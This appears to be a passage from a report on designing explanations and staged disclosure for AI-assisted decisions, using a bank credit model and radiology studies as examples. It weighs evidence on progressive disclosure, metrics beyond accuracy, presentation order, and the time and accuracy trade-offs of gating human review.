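One way to limit misreadings is to show less at first. Springer and Whittaker recommended this after two studies of the E-meter, a web page that rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is as the user types. Its model added up the weights of individual words, and its ratings were off by an average of about 16 points out of 100. One version showed only a meter for the whole text, while the other also coloured each word to show how the model had rated it.

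In the first study, 74 people wrote about an emotional experience with each version. Beforehand, they expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. After using both, they split evenly on which they would choose again. Thirteen people found the colours distracting, although a workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions. Others lost trust in the system because of how it marked single words. For example, one participant's most negative thought depended on the word "isolated", which the model had marked as unimportant.

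The second study interviewed 12 students, half of whom saw the coloured words only after they had finished writing and pressed a button. Several wanted to see only the few words that mattered most. Four thought the coloured words contradicted the meter, for instance because most were green while the meter leaned towards negative. They had assumed every word counted equally, but one strong word such as "upset" could outweigh several mild ones.

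Springer and Whittaker concluded that people start with a rough theory of how a system works and examine it closely only when something surprises them. Simple feedback lets them form that theory without distraction. Their proposed design therefore starts with the overall rating. Pressing a button adds a one-sentence explanation, and further presses add the most influential words, then the remaining words, and eventually details of the data and the model.

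One objection to a simple display is that it hides errors, and the first study supports this. Almost a quarter of the people who preferred the plain meter believed that it took the context of their writing into account, but both versions used the same model, which did not. Springer and Whittaker list hiding potential errors as a possible benefit of simple feedback, but they also note that mistakes in their experiment had little consequence for users. An officer who overestimates a credit model in the same way might assume that it takes the carpenter's hospital stay into account.

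Detail can mislead people too. Students objected that the model treated the word "I" as slightly negative, but other research links frequent use of "I" with low mood. A loan officer might similarly dismiss a correct score because one factor looks irrelevant to her. A designer can keep the simple start and limit both risks by making the detailed stage compulsory and explaining any factor that officers often question.

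A companion paper on the same system, *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018), tested when detail helps. It randomly assigned 41 people to see either the plain E-meter or the version with coloured words, and measured surprise as the gap between a person's own rating of their text and the E-meter's. With the plain meter, the more the system surprised people, the less accurate they thought it was (r = −0.90), but with coloured words this relationship almost disappeared (r = −0.18). People who saw the coloured words thought the system more accurate than people who didn't when its rating differed from their own by more than about one step on the scale. When the ratings matched, the coloured words lowered people's opinion of the system.

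The paper treats the first effect as a benefit, but whether it is one depends on the purpose of the detail. People are good judges of the emotion in their own writing, so a surprising rating was often wrong. The coloured words therefore made the system look better in cases where it had probably failed. When the rating matched the writer's expectation, the words exposed weaknesses, such as counting "thrilled" as positive in "I was not thrilled". A bank would want its officers to know about such weaknesses, even if they then liked the model less.

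Springer (2019), in *Accurate, Fair, and Explainable*, later studied the same question with university advisers who used predictions of their students' performance. The advisers agreed with most of the predictions, but explanations sometimes undermined a prediction, and advisers struggled with features the developers had calculated from other data. Springer recommends that such systems deliberately guide users at first. For a bank, this suggests showing information in a fixed sequence during an officer's first weeks and providing detail on request after that.

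### Opening a stage only when it is needed

Surprise also affects whether people read an explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed predictions by 283 people, who each judged whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice from the student's record, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw which facts had influenced it, shown as highlights in the record, a bar chart or a written text.

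People spent only about half as long on the final choice when the AI agreed with their first one. In 45% of all cases, they made the final choice in less than five seconds. They almost never abandoned a first choice that the AI shared (fewer than 1% of cases).

People were right 75% of the time when they made the final choice in less than two seconds, compared with 67% when they took more than 20 seconds, probably because they were slower on harder cases. Overall, accuracy rose from 65.5% before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it, close to the AI's accuracy of 73%.

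These results suggest that a bank could skip the explanation when the score supports the officer's first judgement. If the score and the officer agree on 30 of her 40 daily applications and each explanation takes 20 seconds to read, skipping it would save ten minutes a day. The companion paper on the E-meter suggests the same, since details shown after an expected rating mostly gave people reasons to think less of the system.

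Like asking for written reasons only after a disagreement, the rule misses mistakes that the officer and the model share. Showing the explanation for a random sample of agreements would catch some of these. It would also keep officers from treating an explanation as a warning and its absence as approval, which they would learn to do if explanations appeared only when the bank suspected a problem.

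A more selective rule could compare reasons as well as conclusions. The officer would mark the fact that weighed most in her first judgement, and the system would show the explanation if the model's largest factor was different. Suppose she had refused the carpenter because the loan was large for his income. The model also labels him high risk, but mainly because of the missed payments. Although the labels agree, the system would show the SHAP values, and she might then remember the hospital stay and reconsider. No experiment has tested this rule, and it would fail if she and the model both gave too much weight to the missed payments.

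### How added stages go wrong

An explanation can persuade people without helping them tell good advice from bad. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, this was clearest among people with no experience of AI who read written explanations. They switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time when it contradicted them and was right, and 73% of the time when they had been right and it was wrong. For people with experience of AI, the figures were 51% and 37%.

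These figures come from an exploratory analysis. Spillner and colleagues also collected the data in two rounds with different AI systems, so the type of explanation may not be the only cause. But a bank that measured only how often officers accepted the model's advice would see a persuasive text as an improvement. It needs to count switches to a correct score and switches to a wrong one separately. If both rates rise together, the text is persuading officers without helping them judge whether the advice is correct.

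Misreadings that carry over from one stage to the next need a more direct correction. *Explanation Navigator* introduces a chatbot that recognises when a user's question goes beyond the current explanation, states why that explanation can't answer it, and then shows one that can. The study tested the chatbot with 316 people, who saw either SHAP values or ICE curves. Some saw only the explanation and a short note about it, some used a limited chatbot that stated what the explanation couldn't answer, and some used the full version. Everyone then answered questions about new applicants without the chatbot, and could reply that the explanation didn't contain the answer.

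| Unanswerable questions that people recognised | Explanation only | Limits stated | Limits stated and a suitable explanation shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

With the full version of the chatbot, users' scores on the questions that the explanation did answer rose by about 13 percentage points. This suggests that they hadn't simply learned to reply "cannot tell" more often, which would have lowered those scores. However, chatbot users spent five or six minutes longer on the whole study, so extra practice may explain part of the gain. The study also had no group that received the second explanation without a statement of the first one's limits.

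A fixed sequence could use the same method without a chatbot. Under the carpenter's SHAP values, the screen could display the note "These bars do not show how his risk would change if he borrowed less, but the next chart does." The order of the plots would then follow the questions officers are likely to ask. The designer should limit the note to the most common misreading, because officers would likely skip a full list of what each plot can't show.

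The bank's records can also make it look as if someone read a stage when they didn't. In their second round, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation telling people to choose the plainly wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow it. This figure probably overstates how often people ignore explanations, because the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where everyone had already chosen correctly and the AI agreed. Some people may also have read the instruction and decided not to obey it.

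Still, most of a loan officer's day resembles that case. If she clicks past the SHAP values on thirty routine applications, the log will record that she opened the values each time, and an auditor may conclude that she checked the model's reasoning. Skipping the explanation stage for routine applications would save time and keep the record accurate.

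## Presenting metrics and training data when deciding whether to adopt a model

A loan officer may lose little by skipping an explanation on a routine application, but the credit committee that chooses the bank's model has far more at stake and should not do the same. Hospital managers and government officials make similar choices, often starting from a single performance figure.

### What one figure leaves out

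Suppose the bank tests two models on 10,000 past borrowers, of whom 500 defaulted. Model A flags nobody as high risk. Model B flags 1,300 people, 350 of whom defaulted.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters caught | 0 | 350 |
| Defaulters missed | 500 | 150 |
| Good borrowers wrongly flagged | 0 | 950 |
| Good borrowers correctly passed | 9,500 | 8,550 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 89% |
| Cost of errors | £5.0 million | £2.45 million |

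The last row assumes that a missed default costs the bank £10,000 and that turning away a good applicant costs it £1,000 in lost profit. B misses 150 defaults and turns away 950 good applicants, which costs the bank £2.45 million. A is six points more accurate but costs more than twice as much, because using it amounts to lending to everyone.

*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns that accuracy can mislead when one outcome is much rarer than the other, or when the two kinds of error have different costs. Both conditions hold here. Accuracy counts a wrongful refusal and a missed default equally, so a committee that compares only 95% with 89% is assuming, probably without noticing, that the two errors cost the same. B catches 350 more defaulters than A but makes 950 more wrongful refusals, so it costs less overall if a missed default costs more than about 2.7 times as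 much as a wrongful refusal (950 ÷ 350).

A model's accuracy can fall even when the model improves. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, examined ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, 23% more tumours were malignant than the model had predicted. When the researchers corrected the probabilities, the model caught more cancers but also raised more false alarms, which lowered its accuracy. Measures that accounted for how harmful each kind of error is stayed the same or improved. A hospital that compared the two versions by accuracy would have kept the uncorrected one.

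A headline figure can also include predictions made too late to serve as early warnings. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) discusses an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's AUROC is the probability that it gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Excluding predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment, it scored 0.47. Much of its apparent skill may therefore have come from data reflecting what clinicians already suspected, so a hospital that wants early warnings needs the second figure.

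People who build models seem to accept that one number isn't enough to judge a model. For *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2020) asked 27 people, almost all with a computing education, whether a single well-designed metric could settle a model's quality, and most disagreed. Model builders may not act on this view when they present to an audience.

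### What experts asked data scientists for

*Are Metrics Enough?* reports interviews with seven data scientists and six subject-matter experts at a large pharmaceutical company. The typical data scientist mentioned performance metrics 11 times, compared with three or four times for the typical expert. Experts wanted to know where a score came from and what the best and worst possible scores would be. Some data scientists kept definitions in an appendix, which helps only if somebody asks, and one expert thought that many people in her position would be too embarrassed to admit they were lost.

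The two groups also disagreed about what counted as good enough. One data scientist described working for months to reduce a model's error, only for the experts to ask, "isn't it still too much?" An expert complained that his team had supplied all the data and still didn't get the results it expected. Both complaints are reasons to agree on the standard before anyone sees the results.

The paper derives nine guidelines from the interviews. Under these guidelines, data scientists should annotate their charts, explain each metric visually, and compare the new model with current practice and a simple baseline. They should also describe the training data, point out unusual cases and state where the model is weak. To suit their audience, they should start slowly, send definitions in advance and use examples tied to the experts' own goals.

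About six months later, four of the six experts returned to try the guidelines. They first heard a presentation about predicting cars' fuel economy, with a table of three error metrics, and then one that followed the guidelines, about predicting house prices. In each case they chose between an existing model and a new one. Afterwards they rated, from 1 to 7, how much each addition had helped them interpret the models' performance.

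| Addition | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Heatmap of errors across subgroups | 7.0 |
| Examples where the new model did worse | 6.75 |
| Description of the data | 6.5 |
| Scatterplot of predicted and actual values | 6.5 |
| Definitions of models and metrics | 6.25 |
| Histograms of predicted and actual values | 6.0 |
| Invitation to ask questions | 5.5 |
| Bar chart of every error, largest first | 2.75 |

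The bar chart looked much the same for both models, so nobody could tell what to conclude from it. One expert said of the description of the data, "Always show this before the numbers."

That remark is the closest thing to evidence about order from these sessions. Everyone heard the plainer presentation first, and the second had a different dataset, a harder task and much more content. The ratings therefore can't show whether order mattered or how much each addition improved the decision. The new model was also better both times, so the sessions didn't test whether the guidelines would help anyone reject a bad model.

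The experts explained why slides suit them poorly. Two wanted to study the charts afterwards, and one of them said she couldn't take in a chart while listening to someone talk. Five of the original six preferred interactive presentations, but a data scientist had seen audiences ask about colours and labels instead of about how the team had collected the data. A document that members read alone, at their own pace, would partly avoid both problems.

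More recent interviews suggest that performance is only part of the decision. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu and Talwalkar (2025) asked experts in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector when they choose to consult AI tools. They found that the choice was influenced by the person's background, their perceptions of the AI, the consequences for them personally, and the implications they see for others. Metrics most directly affect perceptions of the AI. A manager who would take the blame for a default, but never hears from the people the bank turned away, has a reason to favour B that does not appear in the metrics.

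### The two models, stage by stage

The bank could instead hold back the accuracy figures until the end and have each committee member write down an answer at every stage before the discussion begins. The sequence below is a proposal based on the interviews and statistical guidance, and no experiment has tested it.

| Stage | Question to answer | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Costs of each error | How many wrongful refusals are as bad as one missed default? | Each member's ratio, the agreed range and the reasons |
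| 2. Sample cases and training data | Do these people resemble our applicants? | Worrying cases and missing groups |
| 3. Confusion matrix | Which model costs less at the agreed ratio? | The calculation and a provisional choice |
| 4. Calibration plot | Can we trust the scores where they affect a decision? | Score ranges the bank shouldn't rely on |
| 5. Errors by group | Who would bear the mistakes? | Any group for which the bank should limit the model's use |
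| 6. Headline accuracy | Does this change anyone's choice, and why? | Revised choices, with a reason for each change |

**Costs.** The committee settles on a cost of £10,000 for a missed default and £1,000 for a wrongful refusal. At these costs, refusing an applicant whose chance of default is p saves money on average when p × £10,000 is more than (1 − p) × £1,000, so the cut-off is 1/11, or about 9%. The 50% threshold in the carpenter's case would make sense only if both errors cost the same.

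Committee members may reasonably disagree about the ratio. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries, discussing ADNEX, found cut-offs from 5% to 40% acceptable. At 5%, a surgeon accepts 19 needless advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour, compared with 1.5 at 40%. A committee can likewise agree on a range of cut-offs and check whether it would choose the same model at every point in that range.

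People who can't say how many times worse one kind of error is than another can often still choose between two outcomes. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (2025) describes a method that infers a person's priorities from such choices between confusion matrices. For example, a member could be asked to choose between 100 missed defaults with 1,500 wrongful refusals and 200 missed defaults with 500 wrongful refusals. A member who picks the first option thinks a missed default is at least ten times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

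It is better to start from costs than from a minimum such as "the model must catch 90% of defaulters". Van Calster and colleagues advise against setting such a minimum because the cut-off needed to reach 90% depends on the model and on how common the event is, and it may produce far too many false alarms. The same objection applies to agreeing on a maximum false-positive rate in advance.

The costs considered so far are only the bank's. For an applicant, losing a van may mean losing a year's work. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) surveyed crowd workers on which metrics they would prefer for a job-matching system, treating them as people the system might affect. The bank could ask past applicants what they lost by being refused, and record how much their answers would change the ratio.

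**Sample cases.** Members read twelve applications, three chosen at random from each of the four cells of B's confusion matrix. They judge each application before they see B's label and the outcome. B is wrong in half of these cases but about only 11% of borrowers overall, so the page has to give both rates or members will think B is worse than it is. The description of the training data also belongs here, before the numbers, as the expert at the pharmaceutical company suggested.

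Members now see the **confusion matrix** for A and B, without the accuracy row. They multiply the number of each kind of error by its cost and get totals of £5.0 million for A and £2.45 million for B. They should also work out the cost of refusing everyone, which is £9.5 million, because a model isn't worth having unless it costs less than both lending to everyone and refusing everyone.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure called net benefit for this comparison. It is the share of people whom the model correctly flags, minus the share whom it wrongly flags multiplied by the odds of the cut-off. With a cut-off of 1/11, the odds are 0.1:

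Net benefit of B = 350/10,000 − 0.1 × 950/10,000 = 0.0255

A scores 0, and refusing everyone scores −0.045. B's score means it is worth as much to the bank as a model that caught 255 defaulters in every 10,000 borrowers and wrongly flagged nobody. At £10,000 per defaulter, this equals the £2.55 million difference between A and B.

**Calibration plot.** In numbers, B's plot might show the following:

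| B's predicted chance of default | Borrowers | Average prediction | Share who defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | 7,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 3% to 9% | 1,700 | 5% | 5% |
| 9% to 30% | 900 | 18% | 15% |
| Above 30% | 400 | 70% | 54% |

B overestimates the highest risks. This hardly matters for the decision to lend, since a borrower with a 54% chance of default is far above the cut-off. It would matter if the bank also used the scores to set interest rates. Errors in scores near the 9% cut-off deserve more attention, because they could put applicants on the wrong side of it.

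Good calibration alone isn't enough to decide whether to adopt a model. If A gave every borrower a 5% chance of default, its calibration plot would be a single point exactly on the diagonal, but A would be useless for telling one applicant from another.

**Errors by group.** Suppose 1,000 of the borrowers were self-employed.

| | Salaried | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters B caught | 314 of 440 (71%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
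| Good borrowers B wrongly flagged | 668 of 8,560 (8%) | 282 of 940 (30%) |
| Saving from using B instead of A | £2.47 million | £78,000 |

Among borrowers who would have repaid, the self-employed were almost four times as likely as the salaried to be labeled "high risk". B's overall false-positive rate of 10% does not show this difference. The gap in the share of defaulters caught is less certain, because there were only 60 self-employed defaulters and the true share caught in that group could be anywhere from about 47% to 71%.

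As the last row shows, the committee could also adopt B for salaried applicants only and lend to the self-employed as if it had no model. By these figures, that would cost £78,000 more than using B for everyone, but 282 fewer good borrowers would be refused.

Members see the headline accuracy figures last, 95% for A and 89% for B, and by then they can explain the gap. B catches 350 more defaulters than A but wrongly flags 950 more good borrowers, so it gets 600 fewer answers right in 10,000.

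By contrast, an invented committee member sees the accuracy figures first and writes "A, clearly". If the confusion matrix then shows that A caught no defaulters, she will probably change her mind, since the contradiction is hard to miss. But if A had caught 20 defaulters and wrongly flagged 10 good borrowers, its accuracy would be 95.1% and its errors would still cost £4.81 million. She might then see A as cautious but sound, and B's 950 wrongful refusals as a sign of carelessness. This is only an illustration, but it fits the experiments in which an early favourite influenced how people interpreted later facts.

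*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, instead assumes that ministry decision-makers need aggregated results for quick comparison, with the option of looking at criteria such as security or transparency in more detail. That is sensible for a long list, since an official can't take thirty models through six stages each. An aggregate figure can reduce the list to three if it reflects the agreed costs. Ranking the loan models by cost would keep B on the shortlist, while ranking them by accuracy might remove it before anyone examined it in detail.

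### How much to show about the training data

Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, studied how much detail about training data helps people assess AI systems. Their 32 participants used explanations that were either summaries or detailed versions of the same core content, with or without progressive disclosure.

Detailed explanations raised participants' trust in the systems, their sense that the systems were fair, and their perceived understanding. The explanations also raised workload, but participants still preferred them. Progressive disclosure didn't reliably reduce the workload, although participants felt they had learned more with it.

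This favours giving a committee the full description rather than a summary. It provides little evidence about fixed stages, because participants chose what to open. A project page, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, reports that detailed explanations with progressive disclosure caused no more workload than summaries. The published abstract and a workshop paper on the same study both contradict this, so the page's claim is not a reliable basis for design.

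Anik and Bunt (2026) are more cautious about their own results in that workshop paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*. Workload remained moderate even with the detailed explanations, averaging 3.5 on a seven-point scale, but they worry that people may have felt they understood more than they did. They checked understanding by asking for the strengths and weaknesses of each system, but the answers were hard to mark because participants drew different, defensible conclusions from the same information. Some participants also read parts of the detailed explanations and overlooked others, perhaps favouring whatever suited their first impression, and none had to make a decision with real consequences.

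Anik and Bunt suggest testing whether readers understand a key limitation, rather than whether they remember facts, and giving them a way to act on it. A good gate for the bank would be the question "Which of our applicants does this data leave out?" Members who answer "the self-employed" could then ask for the model's errors on that group before they vote.

Whether the description uses words or numbers may matter as much as its length. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) ran 21 experiments with more than 23,000 people, who chose between two options, such as employees, public works projects or hotels. Each choice involved a trade-off, and the researchers varied which side appeared as a number. When hotel ratings were shown as numbers and prices as rows of symbols, 52% of people chose the better-rated, more expensive hotel, compared with 33% when the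 formats were swapped.

Chang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the ease of comparing numbers. People who felt comfortable with numbers were more prone to the effect, so members of a credit committee may be especially susceptible. None of the experiments involved a predictive model, but the same effect could occur when "95% accurate" appears next to "few self-employed borrowers in the training data". Writing the second as "2% of the training cases were self-employed, against 10% of our applicants" would make the comparison fairer.

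### Who fixes the order

The sequence for the two loan models favours B because members consider costs first. By the time they learn that B is less accurate, they have already calculated that it saves £2.55 million. An opponent of B, also using only true statements, could open with three of the 950 good customers it would turn away, then show the accuracy figures, and leave the costs until the end.

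It is unclear how much such choices can affect a decision. Earlier experiments found that people relied more on a system if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) reports two larger studies, with 713 participants in total, in which people worked through simulated model-debugging sessions. The order of what they saw within a session had only a small effect. None of these studies involved a committee comparing models over several weeks, with colleagues who might object.

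The design of a single chart can also sway people. In studies with 818 non-experts, *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) found that people trusted a model more when a different chart made it look less biased, even though its bias hadn't changed. Actually reducing the bias had a larger effect (0.44 standard deviations, against 0.19 for changing the chart). *Sibyl* (2021), which describes a tool for child-welfare screeners, warns that screeners might decide differently if the factors that lower a child's risk score are listed before those that raise it, but does not test this. In a study by Anik and Bunt with 39 people, describing a hiring system's training data in a story rather than in questions and answers changed which problems people criticised and how accurate their criticisms were.

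At many organisations, the team that built the model also prepares the presentation, so it can choose the order, sample cases, comparison groups and chart scales. Someone with no stake in the result should make these choices and write down the reasons. The committee should also fix the error costs before the models are tested. If a missed default cost £2,000 instead of £10,000, B's errors would cost £1.25 million and A's £1.0 million, so someone who knew the results could pick the winner by changing that one assumption.

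Before the final vote, every member should have access to the whole record, including all six stages, the test data behind them, and anything the designer left out, with enough time to read it in any order. A member who distrusts the sequence can then start with the accuracy figures or the 950 refusals and check whether the case for B still holds. This also means not everyone will read the last item in the sequence just before voting.

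Opening the record won't undo every early impression. In the interviews about the credit score, people kept their misreadings even when they had all the explanations. A stronger check is to give half the committee the stages in a different order and compare the two groups' provisional choices before they meet. With six members, the comparison can't prove anything statistically, but if the three who began with costs all want B and the three who began with accuracy all want A, the committee needs to discuss that difference.

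The bank should also keep a record of the vote. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework for policymakers considering how to deal with AI systems, calls for a document that shows how the decision rules led to the final judgement and sets out dissenting views, and for facilitators to confirm that the process was fair. The bank's version would list the cost ratio, each member's choices at stages 3 and 6, and the final votes, with "neither model" among the options. A member who voted against B because of the self-employed borrowers could then state what error rate in that group would change her mind, and the bank could check the actual rate after a year of use.

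## Weighing staged disclosure against a simpler display

Six stages may suit a credit committee that makes few decisions, but a loan officer would have to go through all six forty times a day, and she would make the same decision on most applications with a single screen. A designer therefore has to weigh the errors that staging prevents against the time and effort it adds, and compare its results with those of a good single screen.

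### What staging costs

Time is the easiest burden to measure because the interface can log it. Workload is harder to measure. *Precision Proactivity* (Lepine, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 34 finance professionals who did a complex valuation with help from the language model GPT-4o. The study used the transcripts to estimate how much mental effort came from the task itself and how much came from the way the conversation presented information. Effort from the presentation was associated with lower-quality work, about three times as strongly as task difficulty was. This association was stronger among less experienced people. The best predictor of a decline in quality was the AI switching to a different part of the task unprompted.

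These are correlations, and the study estimated mental load from the text of the conversations. They still suggest a risk for staged interfaces, which also determine what the user sees next. If the officer is working out whether the carpenter's income is steady and the next stage is a calibration plot, the plot may distract her from that question as well as take time to read.

Irritation matters if it leads people to avoid the system. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes ophthalmologists who disliked measures against bias in a decision-support system because the measures added steps, such as justifying certain decisions. The least visible drawback is that people reject some correct outputs. Veterinary radiologists who diagnosed an X-ray before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often even when it was right, which a log of reading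 times would not have shown.

### Second-reader and concurrent modes

Radiologists have used both staged and simultaneous displays for years. In second-reader mode, which is staged, the radiologist reads the scan alone and makes a provisional judgement before seeing the computer's marks, then can revise it. In concurrent mode, the radiologist sees the marks from the start.

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) combines seven studies of software that marks possible lung nodules on CT scans. Nodules are small growths that can be an early sign of cancer. In each study, the same radiologists read the same scans with and without the software.

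| | Second-reader mode | Concurrent mode |
|---|---|---|
| Change in reading time per case | 77.5 seconds longer | 11.4 seconds shorter |
| 95% confidence interval | 57.5 shorter to 212.6 longer | 498.7 shorter to 476.0 longer |
| Studies that measured time | 3 | 2 |
| Nodules found without the software | 20.9% to about 73.5% | 64% to 72% |
| Nodules found with the software | 38% to 85.7% | 80% to 84% |

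Neither change in time is statistically significant. The direction is plausible, since second-reader mode adds a review to a reading the radiologist has already finished. But the interval for concurrent mode extends about eight minutes in either direction, while most of these readings took two to four minutes. Two studies are too few to estimate the time saved.

One of the paper's checks also casts doubt on the concurrent figure. Singh and colleagues report that leaving out either study changes the estimate to exactly zero. With only two studies, leaving one out leaves the other's result, so both results would have to be zero and their average couldn't be 11.4 seconds.

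The figures don't show which mode is more accurate. Readers found more nodules with the software in both modes, with a pooled gain of about 14 percentage points across three studies. The narrower range in concurrent mode probably reflects newer software and more similar studies. False alarms also increased, by 0.05 to 1.86 per scan, in four of the five studies that counted them.

Two studies of brain aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery) suggest that reading time depends on how people use the AI's marks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) told nine radiologists to look at the AI's marks before the original scan. Average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds, and the share of aneurysms they found rose from 88% to 97%.

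When the AI had marked something harmless, the three least experienced radiologists did worse with the marks than without them. The share of these spots they rated as certainly clear fell from 63% without the marks to 23% with them, and the number of follow-up MRI scans they recommended rose from 9 to 21. The three most experienced radiologists rated the spots as certainly clear 63% of the time either way.

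In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (Di Noto, Jankowski and colleagues, 2025), two radiologists could view an AI-marked copy of each scan beside the original, in whichever order they liked. Both took longer with the AI than without it, and neither found significantly more aneurysms. The software found 74% of the aneurysms, while the radiologists found 78% and 87% unaided, so they had good reason to keep searching for themselves, and the marked copy gave them one more image to check.

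A simultaneous display may therefore save time mainly when people search less for themselves, which is also when they are likely to miss whatever the software misses. Some radiologists in the study by Kim and colleagues warned of this complacency. Singh and colleagues add that trainees who always see the marks first may never learn to find nodules without them. They therefore suggest using concurrent mode selectively and having radiologists sometimes read alone first. Second-reader mode provides that practice, a benefit that a comparison of seconds per case leaves out.

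### How far a plain display gets

The staged puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues is one of three experiments. In the other two, each participant saw everything at once on a single screen. Those two experiments tested which information helps, so they can't show whether staging it would help more.

In one experiment, 100 students attempted ten hard visual puzzles, chosen so that the AI was right on six. Students without AI solved 24.6% of them. The four groups that saw the AI's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, whether the answer appeared alone or with a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option. These four groups didn't differ significantly, though with 20 people in each, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the added information. Most of the gain clearly came from the answer.

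The other experiment used ten verbal logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Eighty students took part, and the AI was again right on six of the ten.

| What the screen showed | Correct answers | Agreement with correct outputs | Error recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
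| Answer and an AI-written explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

AI-written explanations raised accuracy by 24 percentage points, and only the students who saw them did better than the AI, which was 60% accurate. These students accepted more of the AI's correct answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. Gates, such as a delay or a required first answer, have tended to help people correct more errors but also led them to accept fewer correct answers, whereas changing the content improved both here. The students still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

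A fair test of staging compares it with the best single screen the bank could build. If officers currently see only "high risk", adding the 62% and how often that label proves wrong might prevent many of the same errors as a four-stage sequence. The added information would take a few seconds to read.

### A break-even rule

Staging is worth its cost on average when:

fall in error rate × cost of an error > added time × cost of staff time

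Suppose staging adds 77.5 seconds per case, staff cost £120 an hour and an error costs £1,000. The added time costs 77.5 ÷ 3,600 × £120, or about £2.58 per case. To cover this, the error rate must fall by at least 0.26 percentage points, or about one fewer error in every 387 cases. The table shows how this threshold changes with the added time and the cost of an error, with staff still at £120 an hour.

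| Added time per case | Error costs £100 | Error costs £1,000 | Error costs £10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.33 points | 0.03 points | 0.003 points |
| 77.5 seconds | 2.58 points | 0.26 points | 0.03 points |
| 5 minutes | 10 points | 1 point | 0.1 points |

The added time should be measured against the display the organisation would otherwise use. The 77.5 seconds is the difference between second-reader mode and no software. If both pooled estimates are accurate, second-reader mode would take 88.9 seconds longer than concurrent mode, which raises the threshold from 0.26 to about 0.30 points.

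Most of these thresholds are smaller than any change the experiments on staging could have detected. So when errors are expensive, the main uncertainty is whether staging reduces them at all. If it increases errors, it isn't worth using even if it adds no time.

The rule needs adjusting when some errors cost more than others. Suppose, as before, that a missed default costs the bank £10,000 and a wrongful refusal costs £1,000. In 1,000 applications, a gate prevents two missed defaults but causes ten wrongful refusals. Officers make eight more errors overall, but the bank avoids £20,000 of losses, loses £10,000 in profit and spends £2,583 on staff time, which leaves it £7,417 better off. The ten wrongly refused applicants are worse off, and the bank's calculation leaves out their losses unless somebody adds them.

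Valuing the extra time at the officer's wage can also understate its effects. An extra 77.5 seconds on each of forty applications takes 52 minutes of her day. If she has no slack, some applicants will wait until the next day. In an emergency department, the delay can harm patients.

### When the model is far more accurate than the person

The effect of a gate on accuracy depends on how often the model is right. If *m* is the model's accuracy, *A* is agreement with correct outputs and *R* is error recovery, then:

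final accuracy = *m* × *A* + (1 − *m*) × *R*

Suppose a gate lowers agreement with correct outputs from 95% to 90% and raises error recovery from 10% to 25%. These figures are invented, but forcing designs have produced a similar pattern.

| Model's accuracy | Final accuracy without the gate | Final accuracy with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| 75% | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| 83% | 80.6% | 79.0% |

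The same gate helps people who work with the weakest model and harms people who work with the strongest, because a more accurate model gives them more correct outputs to reject and fewer errors to catch. For every point of agreement it removes, the gate must add at least 1.5 points of error recovery when the model is 60% accurate, and at least 4.9 points when it is 83% accurate.

Asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis before they see an AI's could do more harm than good if it makes them reluctant to change their minds. In Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), an AI system correctly diagnosed 83% of very difficult medical cases, while generalist doctors with reference materials diagnosed 36%. Suppose the doctors could also solve 36% of the cases that the AI got wrong, which is generous because those cases are probably harder than average. A doctor who knew exactly when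 to overrule the AI would then reach about 89%, six points above the AI alone, while one who always kept their first answer would stay at 36%.

The study doesn't test this directly, because the doctors and the AI worked separately. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that it was also a simulation and did not establish patient outcomes. The doctors were generalists, who would normally refer such cases to specialists. A specialist's error recovery might be high enough to justify a gate.

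The formula should also use the model's accuracy on the kind of case at hand. A credit model that is right 87% of the time overall may do much worse with self-employed applicants. The officer may also know something that isn't in the model's inputs, such as the carpenter's stay in hospital. In those cases the model makes more errors, and she is more likely to catch them.

### Time pressure and repetition

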